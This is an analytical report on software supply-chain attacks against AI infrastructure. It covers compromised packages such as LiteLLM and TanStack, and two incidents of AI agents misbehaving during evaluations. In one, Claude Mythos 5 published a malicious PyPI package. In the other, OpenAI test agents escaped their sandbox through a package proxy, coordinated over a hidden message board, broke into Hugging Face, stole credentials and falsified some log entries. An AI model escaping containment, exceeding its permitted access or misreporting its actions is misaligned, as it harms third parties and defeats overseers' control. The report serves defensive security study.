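In an invented example, a scanner finds 300 CVEs in an inference server's image. If 200 are in packages that never run, 30 of the rest already have the distributor's fix, and 60 are in functions that no outside input can reach, ten are left. A second image has 40 CVEs, but 15 are in its web layer and video decoder. An outsider would have more ways into the second image, despite its lower total.

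A scan can also miss flaws when one package contains a compiled copy of another project's code, because the scanner may list only the outer package. OpenCV, for example, can contain a compiled copy of FFmpeg.

If an agent already has root inside its container, the most important flaws are those in the host's kernel, runC and GPU toolkit. Image scans don't cover these components, so even if an image has no known flaws, any code inside the container may be able to take over the host.

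## Incident reports: compromised packages and model repositories

The flaws described so far were accidents, but attackers can also make a dependency malicious. Most of the public evidence about such attacks comes from package maintainers and the companies that installed the compromised packages. The attackers mainly stole credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give people and programs access to other systems.

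### Two early cases

PyTorch distributes daily test versions from its own server. In December 2022 these versions depended on a package called torchtriton, which was on PyTorch's server but not on PyPI. An attacker registered the name on PyPI, and Python's installer installed that copy instead of the real one. PyTorch's maintainers warned that anyone who had installed a test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the counterfeit, which sent SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and other files to the attacker. The ordinary release of PyTorch was safe. The maintainers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

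In December 2024, attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to Ultralytics' software for its YOLO image models. They got in through the company's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its code. The first malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. According to PyPI's analysis, the attackers published two more versions two days later, using a publishing token that Ultralytics had not revoked.

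Unclaimed names, build pipelines and unrevoked credentials all came up again in 2026.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and server that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Machines that run it often hold keys to several AI services. SOCRadar, a security company, estimates that LiteLLM is downloaded about 3.4 million times a day.

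The attack began with a different tool, Trivy, which checks software for known vulnerabilities. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces it to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw took a privileged access token from Trivy's build pipeline. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some access remained. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used this access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it got the malicious one.

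On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Both contained code to collect cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets. In the second version, this code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers seem to have bypassed its normal release process and uploaded the packages directly, possibly through a maintainer's PyPI account. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it uses fixed versions of its dependencies.

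A bug in the malware exposed the attack. According to Trend Micro, the malware kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed.

Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to England's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. Integrity360, a security company, dates the discovery to 11:48, which is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's account because it falls about half an hour after the quarantine. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without pinning a version to check their systems, and that longer period is the safer one to use.

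### How many organisations LiteLLM affected

The best-known confirmed victim is Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta then paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. A supplier like Mercor may not hold model weights, but its files can reveal how its customers train their models.

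Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms. In August, SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reported an estimate by the security company CloudSEK of 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK cautioned that the figures were a reconstruction of who might have been exposed and needed independent checking.

The number of pipelines is probably much too high. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a leaked archive of 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were data captured from build machines. The pipeline figure therefore seems to count files, and one pipeline can produce many files.

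Most of the exposure also came from Trivy, not LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. The records cover build systems, so they may miss people who installed LiteLLM on their own computers. SOCRadar cites an assessment by the EU's security team that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

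SOCRadar's records include 321 organisations with exposed Amazon cloud keys and 157 with exposed OpenAI API keys. Nvidia is listed with 153 secrets. A match means that a captured file probably came from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used the credentials in it.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM responded to the March attack with a new build pipeline and stricter release checks. But on 21 October attackers published another malicious version, this time to LiteLLM's container registries as well as PyPI.

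*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of the company's code.

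A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have been more conspicuous.

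LiteLLM noticed the malicious release after about 80 minutes. PyPI's copies were frozen within 103 minutes of publication, but the container images stayed up for 160 minutes, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but the October attacker has not been identified.

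### The npm campaign of May 2026

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of free tools for building web interfaces. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes three weaknesses that the attacker combined. One of TanStack's automated checks ran code that strangers had proposed, and that code could write to a cache that the release process also used. When the release process next ran, it loaded the attacker's files, which took a temporary publishing token from the build machine's memory.

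An outside researcher reported the packages about 20 minutes later. TanStack had no alerts of its own and considered itself lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which drew attention to it. Removing the packages took hours longer because npm normally doesn't let maintainers delete a package that other packages depend on.

The malware was also a worm. It searched each victim's machine for credentials, looked up other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions of them. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts over 170 compromised packages on npm and two on PyPI. Security researchers call the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud and attribute it to TeamPCP.

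TanStack's malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built. The SLSA project, which sets standards for these attestations, confirms that the signatures were genuine (SLSA, 2026). The attestations named TanStack's real repository and release process because the attacker had published from inside that process.

Several reports went further and said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees. Level 3 requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache and that a build can't reach the signing credentials, and the attack did both. npm's own attestations meet only Level 2, which has neither requirement. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but TanStack also describes a shared cache and a stolen token. The attack shows that malware can carry a valid signature, which limits what provenance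 can prove in general, but it doesn't show that Level 3 failed.

### Two AI developers hit by the campaign

OpenAI found malware from the TanStack npm attack on two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers used the devices to reach some internal code repositories and took "only limited credential material". These repositories contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or had misused the credentials.

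After an earlier attack involving another npm package, Axios, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that delay installing newly published packages, but the two devices didn't have them yet. OpenAI says the settings would have stopped the download, which is plausible because the compromised TanStack packages were discovered quickly.

The worm spread to software from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Infected versions of the packages used to connect to its models appeared on npm and PyPI. According to GitLab, the npm versions were available for just over three hours. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says these didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but the PyPI version stole credentials on Linux machines.

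Mistral traced the infection to one developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure. It closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the attack. But the attackers offered 450 Mistral code repositories for sale, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. GajShield, a security company, writes that Mistral confirmed its code management system was compromised but denied that the attackers had reached its hosted services, user data or research environments. Mistral's customer advisory doesn't mention that system. Stolen code can reveal how a company trains and runs its models, but there is no public indication that the repositories contained weights.

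### The fake privacy filter on Hugging Face

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone then uploaded a repository to Hugging Face with a similar name and a description copied almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the page had instructions for users to run a script that came with the model. On Windows, the script secretly downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials, but the attack failed on Linux and Macs.

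As with the NeMo and Transformers flaws, the danger was outside the weights. But here users had to run the script themselves, and the copied description made doing so seem normal.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically created accounts. This is good evidence that the likes were fake, but weaker evidence that the downloads were inflated, since a program can download a file repeatedly without an account. Nobody has published a count of real victims. The number could be a small fraction of 244,000, and people who downloaded the files but never ran the script on Windows were safe.

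HiddenLayer identified the malware on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face. The Hacker News (2026) confirms that Hugging Face disabled the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly identical malware, several of them named after popular open models. Another account had uploaded these six on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier, whereas the repository that faked its popularity was noticed within a day.

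### A package published by Claude Mythos 5

In one 2026 case the attacker was an AI model. Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 found setup instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI so that the company's machines would install it. The PyTorch attacker had used the same kind of gap in 2022.

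The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email providers it first tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried several ways to get money for one, but failed. Eventually it found an email provider that didn't require a number, opened the account and uploaded the package.

The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new Python packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. Because the scanner had to run untrusted code, it should not have had access to useful credentials.

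PyPI's automated security systems removed the package, but nobody connected it to Anthropic until the company reviewed its test records in July. By the end of that month, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations affected by this and two other incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The tests ran on machines without access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

Early on, the model considered that its actions might be real, and reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the date was in 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. When scanners began installing the package, the model took them for part of the exercise and never reconsidered.

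Anthropic considers the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were following their instructions and had been told that they were offline. But it also says that the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing the package fell "short of ideal behavior" whatever the model believed, and it plans more training on this. The second point seems more important for this case. The false instructions explain why the model first believed it was in a simulation, but not why it dismissed the possibility of harming real people on the basis of two weak clues, when it had already recognised that possibility and could have stopped.

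### Credentials and the route to the weights

| Case | How the attacker got in | Time to discovery or removal | What the attacker is known to have reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2022 | Unclaimed package name | About 5 days | Credentials and other files |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Build pipeline, then an unrevoked token | About 12 hours for the first version | Computing power |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious scanner in the build pipeline | 40 minutes to 3 hours | Credentials; a breach at Mercor |
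| npm campaign, May 2026 | Build pipeline, then stolen credentials | About 20 minutes for TanStack | Credentials and source code |
| Fake privacy filter, May 2026 | Imitation of an OpenAI model | Under 18 hours | Passwords and browser sessions, number of victims unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Unclaimed package name | About 1 hour to removal | Credentials and one company's systems |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked key | About 80 minutes | Credentials |

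None of these cases is publicly known to have led to the theft of a frontier model's weights. But weights are files, so an attacker with a stolen cloud key that can read the right storage can download them without exploiting a faulty decoder or escaping a container. Stolen credentials can also give access to build pipelines, where an attacker could add code to the software that loads the weights. An OpenAI API key is less useful, because it lets an attacker send requests to a model at someone else's expense but not download the model.

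An attacker can still get in if an organisation fails to replace even one stolen credential. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran a malicious TanStack package on 11 May within about a minute of its publication, long before anyone had reported it. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company thought it had replaced all the leaked credentials but had missed one. Three days later, an attacker used it to start copying all of the company's code repositories. Grafana Labs refused to pay a ransom and found no intrusion into customers' production systems.

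By the same arithmetic as for the 200 components, a company with 500 credentials and an independent 0.5% chance of missing each one (an invented figure) would miss at least one about 92% of the time. In practice, companies tend to miss whole groups of credentials that nobody has listed. Limits on outgoing data, like those in RAND's plan, would still slow a thief with a valid key, unless the key also lets the thief change the limits.

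### Limits of self-reported incidents

When a company reports "no evidence" of theft, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has thorough records that show nothing or just few records. OpenAI hired a forensics firm but published only OpenAI's own conclusions, and its statement covers "intellectual property" without mentioning weights separately. Grafana Labs provided stronger evidence by giving the security company Mandiant access to its logs and quoting Mandiant's finding that nobody had tampered with the code delivered to users.

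Early accounts can be wrong even when the company is honest. Wang writes that some of LiteLLM's updates during the October investigation turned out to be inaccurate or incomplete. Grafana Labs learned that it had missed a credential only after the attacker had demanded money.

Very few victims report anything. SOCRadar's records cover more than 2,000 organisations, but only a handful have publicly described what happened to them, and some may not know that they lost data. The known cases were also unusually easy to notice. The March LiteLLM malware crashed machines, the TanStack malware broke tests, and the fake privacy filter reached the top of a public list. Malicious packages in general therefore probably take longer to detect than the minutes or hours seen in these cases. Those times are an even poorer guide to detecting an attacker who wants one company's weights and could write a package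 that does nothing on anyone else's machine.

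## Incident report: the package proxy flaw at OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox through flaws in a package proxy and broke into Hugging Face. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published timelines, JFrog published fixes for the proxy, and outside researchers read many of the agents' records.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to write a working attack on faulty software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards of its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part.

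### Why OpenAI ran a package proxy

The test containers had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI said it used this setup to let agents install the packages they needed while reducing outside access and making installation more reliable.

Using a proxy was a reasonable design. If containers fetch packages themselves, the firewall has to let thousands of them contact outside servers. With a proxy, the firewall can block all the containers from doing so, and the security team has one service to watch. The proxy's stored copies also let work continue when a public registry is down.

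The weakness is that the proxy's own code decides which outside addresses to contact. A server-side request forgery flaw lets a user make a server contact other addresses, so in a package proxy it can give the user general internet access. The firewall around the containers still works, but it doesn't block this traffic because the traffic comes from the proxy.

Many agents also used the same Artifactory login, which allowed them to store files as well as download them. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore leave messages for each other.

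A separate firewall around the proxy could have restricted it to package registries, even if the proxy's code had flaws. Any such restriction at OpenAI must have been loose, because the agents reached a public bug tracker through Artifactory. A stricter option is to fill a package store in advance and give it no internet access, but then agents can't install packages that nobody anticipated.

### Misuse from May to early July

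On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking others to upload a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. This required only the shared login, not a software flaw.

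On 26 May, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took over Artifactory. A flaw in how it renewed login tokens let them turn the shared login into administrator access. They then installed plugins that ran commands on Artifactory's server, and they kept control until 4 July.

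On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Staff who investigated the next day found an unauthorised user and plugins, nine days after the takeover. The LiteLLM malware was discovered in a similar way in March, after machines crashed. OpenAI had already had two better warnings, in late May and on 27 June, when people saw what the agents were doing but nobody stopped it.

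### One flaw fixed, others left

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, withdrew the shared login from new runs, blocked the faulty token function and restricted the requests agents could make. It reported the token flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt version went online. OpenAI says they used a separate, previously unknown flaw.

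The repair blocked the known route to administrator access. But agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since May without that access, and the rebuilt service still had an internet connection they could misuse.

Artifactory had many other flaws. JFrog's advisory list has 20 entries for the product from December 2021 to January 2026, and 43 from 27 July to 28 August 2026. JFrog had fixed some of the 43 in earlier versions, and the increase partly reflects closer scrutiny by people and AI models. Still, most of the flaws had probably been in the software for some time before anyone reported them.

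Fixing a single flaw can achieve little. Suppose, hypothetically, that a proxy has ten unknown flaws that would each let an agent out, and that agents in a large test have an independent 20% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find at least one is 89%, and fixing one flaw lowers it to 87%. Cutting the proxy's own internet connection would stop agents from using any of the ten to reach the internet.

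Nobody can confirm that a service has no flaws, so operators can't make that a condition for restarting a test. But before restarting, they can consider what the agents could do if they found another flaw. On 7 July, agents at OpenAI that found one could still have reached the internet, as they had in May.

Rebuilding Artifactory erased the message board but didn't change the research model, which had trained while agents could use the board and the internet. OpenAI later found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. On 8 July, the model's agents found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory.

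The test gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Stronger container isolation alone would not have kept the agents offline. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root in the virtual machine around their sandbox. One tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it connected through Artifactory instead.

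### Two flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material about ExploitGym. On 9 July, they took over an application that required no login and used it as a base for the attack. A customer was running the application on Modal, a cloud computing company, which said its own platform was not compromised. The next day, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

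Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, so they open files from strangers, as an inference server does when it decodes a customer's video. The agents exploited two classes of flaw in this processing.

The first involved HDF5, a file format for scientific data. HDF5 files can refer to data stored in other files, and Hugging Face's servers followed these references even when they pointed to the servers' own local files. A malicious dataset could therefore make a server reveal those files, including credentials. The feature worked as designed but was unsafe to use on files from strangers, especially on servers that held credentials for other systems.

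The second was in fsspec, a Python library for reading data from many kinds of storage, which evaluated templates in a dataset's description without restricting what they could do. A malicious dataset could therefore run code on the server. The same kind of flaw had appeared in SGLang's handling of chat templates.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described both flaws as ways to run code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a later, more detailed timeline, in which the HDF5 flaw only revealed files. OpenAI's account matches the later timeline. Hugging Face says it has closed the routes that the agents used to run code.

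### What the agents reached

The agents first obtained a server's credentials early on 11 July and first ran code that afternoon. According to OpenAI, they needed less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrative access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers and gained root on at least one production machine. They also copied four private code repositories and took credentials for cloud services, the company's private network and its messaging platform.

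On 13 July, an agent changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change. Nobody merged it, and it didn't reach any release. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its container images and published packages were clean. Many developers load models from Hugging Face, so an attacker who altered popular ones might have reached far more organisations through flaws like those in NeMo and Transformers.

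Hugging Face says the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, whose names suggest links to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark. That count covers only part of the intrusion because it excludes Hugging Face's own code and credentials.

The most widely reported number is the total of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered for 9 to 13 July. Many of these took place outside Hugging Face, on the machine the agents used as a base. The total is a minimum because it includes only actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct.

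Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

### How the companies connected the two events

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing which model had carried it out. It used AI to analyse the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards wrongly flagged the attack records as a hacking attempt. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

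OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, not knowing that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to another ExploitGym run. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, 13 days after its agents had regained internet access.

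OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect a different incident.

### A substituted container image

From 9 July, agents also tried to use Artifactory's image cache to take over containers inside OpenAI. Artifactory stores container images as well as packages, so new containers can start from a local copy. A flaw in this cache, CVE-2026-66384, let agents store their own image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any container that later used the image with that name could have run the agents' code.

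OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that anything downloaded or ran the image from the cache. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to get Artifactory to serve modified images but did not see them succeed. Luck may have played a part, because the outcome depended on whether OpenAI's systems requested the image while the substitute was in the cache.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists the flaw's severity score as only 5.3 and credits an OpenAI researcher with finding it. The score is based on the assumption that an attacker needs a login and favourable conditions, and can alter data but not read it. But an attacker who alters an image in a cache may be able to run code on every machine that uses it.

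Versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 fix this flaw. An operator who installed 7.161.15, the version with JFrog's main fixes for the incident, was still vulnerable to it.

stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) notes that CVE-2026-66384 is on CISA's list of exploited flaws. *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) dates the entry to 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its technical report. The listing may therefore reflect only exploitation by OpenAI's own agents.

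The Stack described CVE-2026-66384 as the critical flaw that the agents used to escape, but OpenAI's report treats the image substitution as a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems that didn't contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### A stolen key and a public kernel flaw

On 13 July, agents ran code on the Artifactory server by exploiting a deserialization flaw in how it handled Ruby packages. They took the secret key that Artifactory uses to sign login tokens and could then create their own administrator logins.

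Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache. The key still worked, so they could become administrators without exploiting the Ruby flaw again. A software update would have fixed the flaw, but someone also had to replace the stolen key, as at LiteLLM and Grafana Labs.

Also on 19 July, agents in a separate test run used CVE-2026-53362, a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. They adapted published attack code, escaped from an Artifactory container and gained root on the host machine. Unlike the unknown flaws in Artifactory, OpenAI could have found this one by checking its kernel version against a public list.

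OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials. At 15:59, they gained root access through the kernel flaw. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Agents also became administrators of the whole cluster and created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet.

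Responders later disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from this research environment and moved the agents' workloads to microVMs.

### The eight flaws credited to OpenAI

In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counts eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15. JFrog's advisories list nine flaws fixed in that version, so someone else probably reported at least one. Three of the nine let users make Artifactory send requests to unintended addresses. Others let them gain more rights, write files where they shouldn't, read secrets or exploit unsafe deserialization.

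JFrog rates five of the nine flaws as high severity and four as medium, but ToolsLib (2026) reports that, according to the release notes, an attacker could combine several of them into a critical attack. The flaws in the vLLM and Triton cases could be combined in the same way.

The agents may not have used all eight flaws, since OpenAI (2026) explains that it also reported flaws that its models identified during the review after the incident. OpenAI found more than eight flaws in total. JFrog's advisories of 12 August include CVE-2026-66384 and others, such as a flaw with a score of 8.1 that let attackers place untrusted packages in the cache. MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* also credits that flaw to an OpenAI researcher.

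| Software | Class of flaw | What agents gained | When they used it | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | Faulty token renewal | Administrator access | 26 June | 7.146.27 |
| Artifactory | Server-side requests | Internet access | 26 May and from 8 July | 7.161.15 for at least three such flaws |
| Artifactory | Image stored under the wrong name | A substituted image that nothing is known to have run | From 9 July | 7.161.16 |
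| Hugging Face's dataset processing | References to local files | Credentials | 11 July | Fixed by Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Unrestricted templates | Code on 41 workers | From 11 July | Fixed by Hugging Face |
| Artifactory | Unsafe deserialization | The key for signing logins | 13 July | 7.161.15 |
| Linux kernel | Already public flaw | Root on the host | 19 July | A kernel update |

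OpenAI gives CVE numbers only for the image flaw and the kernel flaw. The fixed versions for the other Artifactory flaws come from matching OpenAI's descriptions to JFrog's advisories. The advisories are brief, so the matches are probably correct.

### Where JFrog's account differs from OpenAI's

JFrog stresses in its release notes that the combined attack is critical when Anonymous Access is on. This setting lets people use Artifactory without logging in. It is off by default, and ToolsLib notes that it is not recommended for production. Readers could conclude from this that the danger came mainly from an unusual configuration.

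OpenAI doesn't say whether the setting was on, but after the rebuild its agents used parts of Artifactory without logging in. OpenAI may have turned the setting on, since it had just withdrawn the shared login and agents still needed packages. Or a flaw may have let the agents in, because JFrog has since fixed one that could give strangers an anonymous user's token even when the setting was off.

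Anonymous Access matters less for a sandbox than JFrog's emphasis on it suggests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026) describes one of the flaws that made Artifactory contact arbitrary addresses, and gives it a severity score of 6.5. Any user with a login could exploit it, and enabling Anonymous Access only removed the need to log in. An agent that installs packages through a proxy must have either a login or anonymous access, so leaving the setting off, as it is by default, would not have protected OpenAI from this flaw. The takeover in June also began with an ordinary login.

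The companies' dates are hard to reconcile too. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", but doesn't identify that event. If it was the incident OpenAI opened on 5 July, then the "fully patched" system was the one the agents got through on 8 July. If it was the alert of 19 July, the agents had already misused Artifactory for more than two months.

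JFrog published its advisory for the token flaw on 27 July, 21 days after OpenAI reported it. Other customers may have received the fix earlier in a routine update, but until then no advisory explained why it was urgent. A month later, other attackers exploited another Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

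JFrog also reports that the chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, more than twice the highest price for a zero-day in RAND's survey. This method might not be cheap for an outside attacker, but OpenAI was using the computing time for tests anyway, and its agents found several flaws.

### What the reports say about model weights

OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, but it doesn't say whether its agents reached model weights, tried to, or could have. It also doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to places where weights are stored. There is no public evidence that the agents copied or read weights, but the published reports don't rule it out.

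According to OpenAI, by 23 July it had shut down the research model and related models and locked down their weights. It later moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted other copies from the research systems and began changing the encryption keys. It also promised to control access to weights more tightly in general.

These steps don't imply that anyone took the weights. OpenAI had good reason to stop its staff from running a model that had just attacked another company, and changing the encryption keys would be a sensible precaution after agents had read so many secrets, whether or not those secrets included the keys to the weights.

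The cluster that the agents took over on 19 July supported the virtual machines for agent tests. If OpenAI kept the model weights on other systems, the agents may have been several steps away from them, or much closer if the test cluster shared administrators or credentials with those systems. OpenAI has not published enough about its network to determine which was true.

Hugging Face also stores private models for its customers. It says the agents accessed no customer models, and its own records support this. This statement is much clearer than the one OpenAI made about its own systems.

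### What METR and Redwood Research checked

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' runs. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they note in the report.

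They looked mainly at what the agents did and thought from 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine the misuse in training runs, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated and responded. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. Their work therefore provides no independent evidence about the delay on 19 July, the 956 secrets or the safety of the weights.

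OpenAI and Hugging Face first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already knew how to produce the answers and believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, its scoring system didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

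Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents tried to disguise what they had done, and that about 7% of the records they examined contained false entries about the agents' actions. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different sets of logs, but neither report explains the difference.

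The evidence for the other parts of the account varies. Hugging Face had its own platform logs, so its account of the intrusion doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI, though Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI contributed to the detailed timeline. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the Artifactory flaws. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but only OpenAI's summary of that work is public. Public knowledge of what happened inside OpenAI's network after 13 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

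## Log reviews: sandbox failures that needed no software flaw

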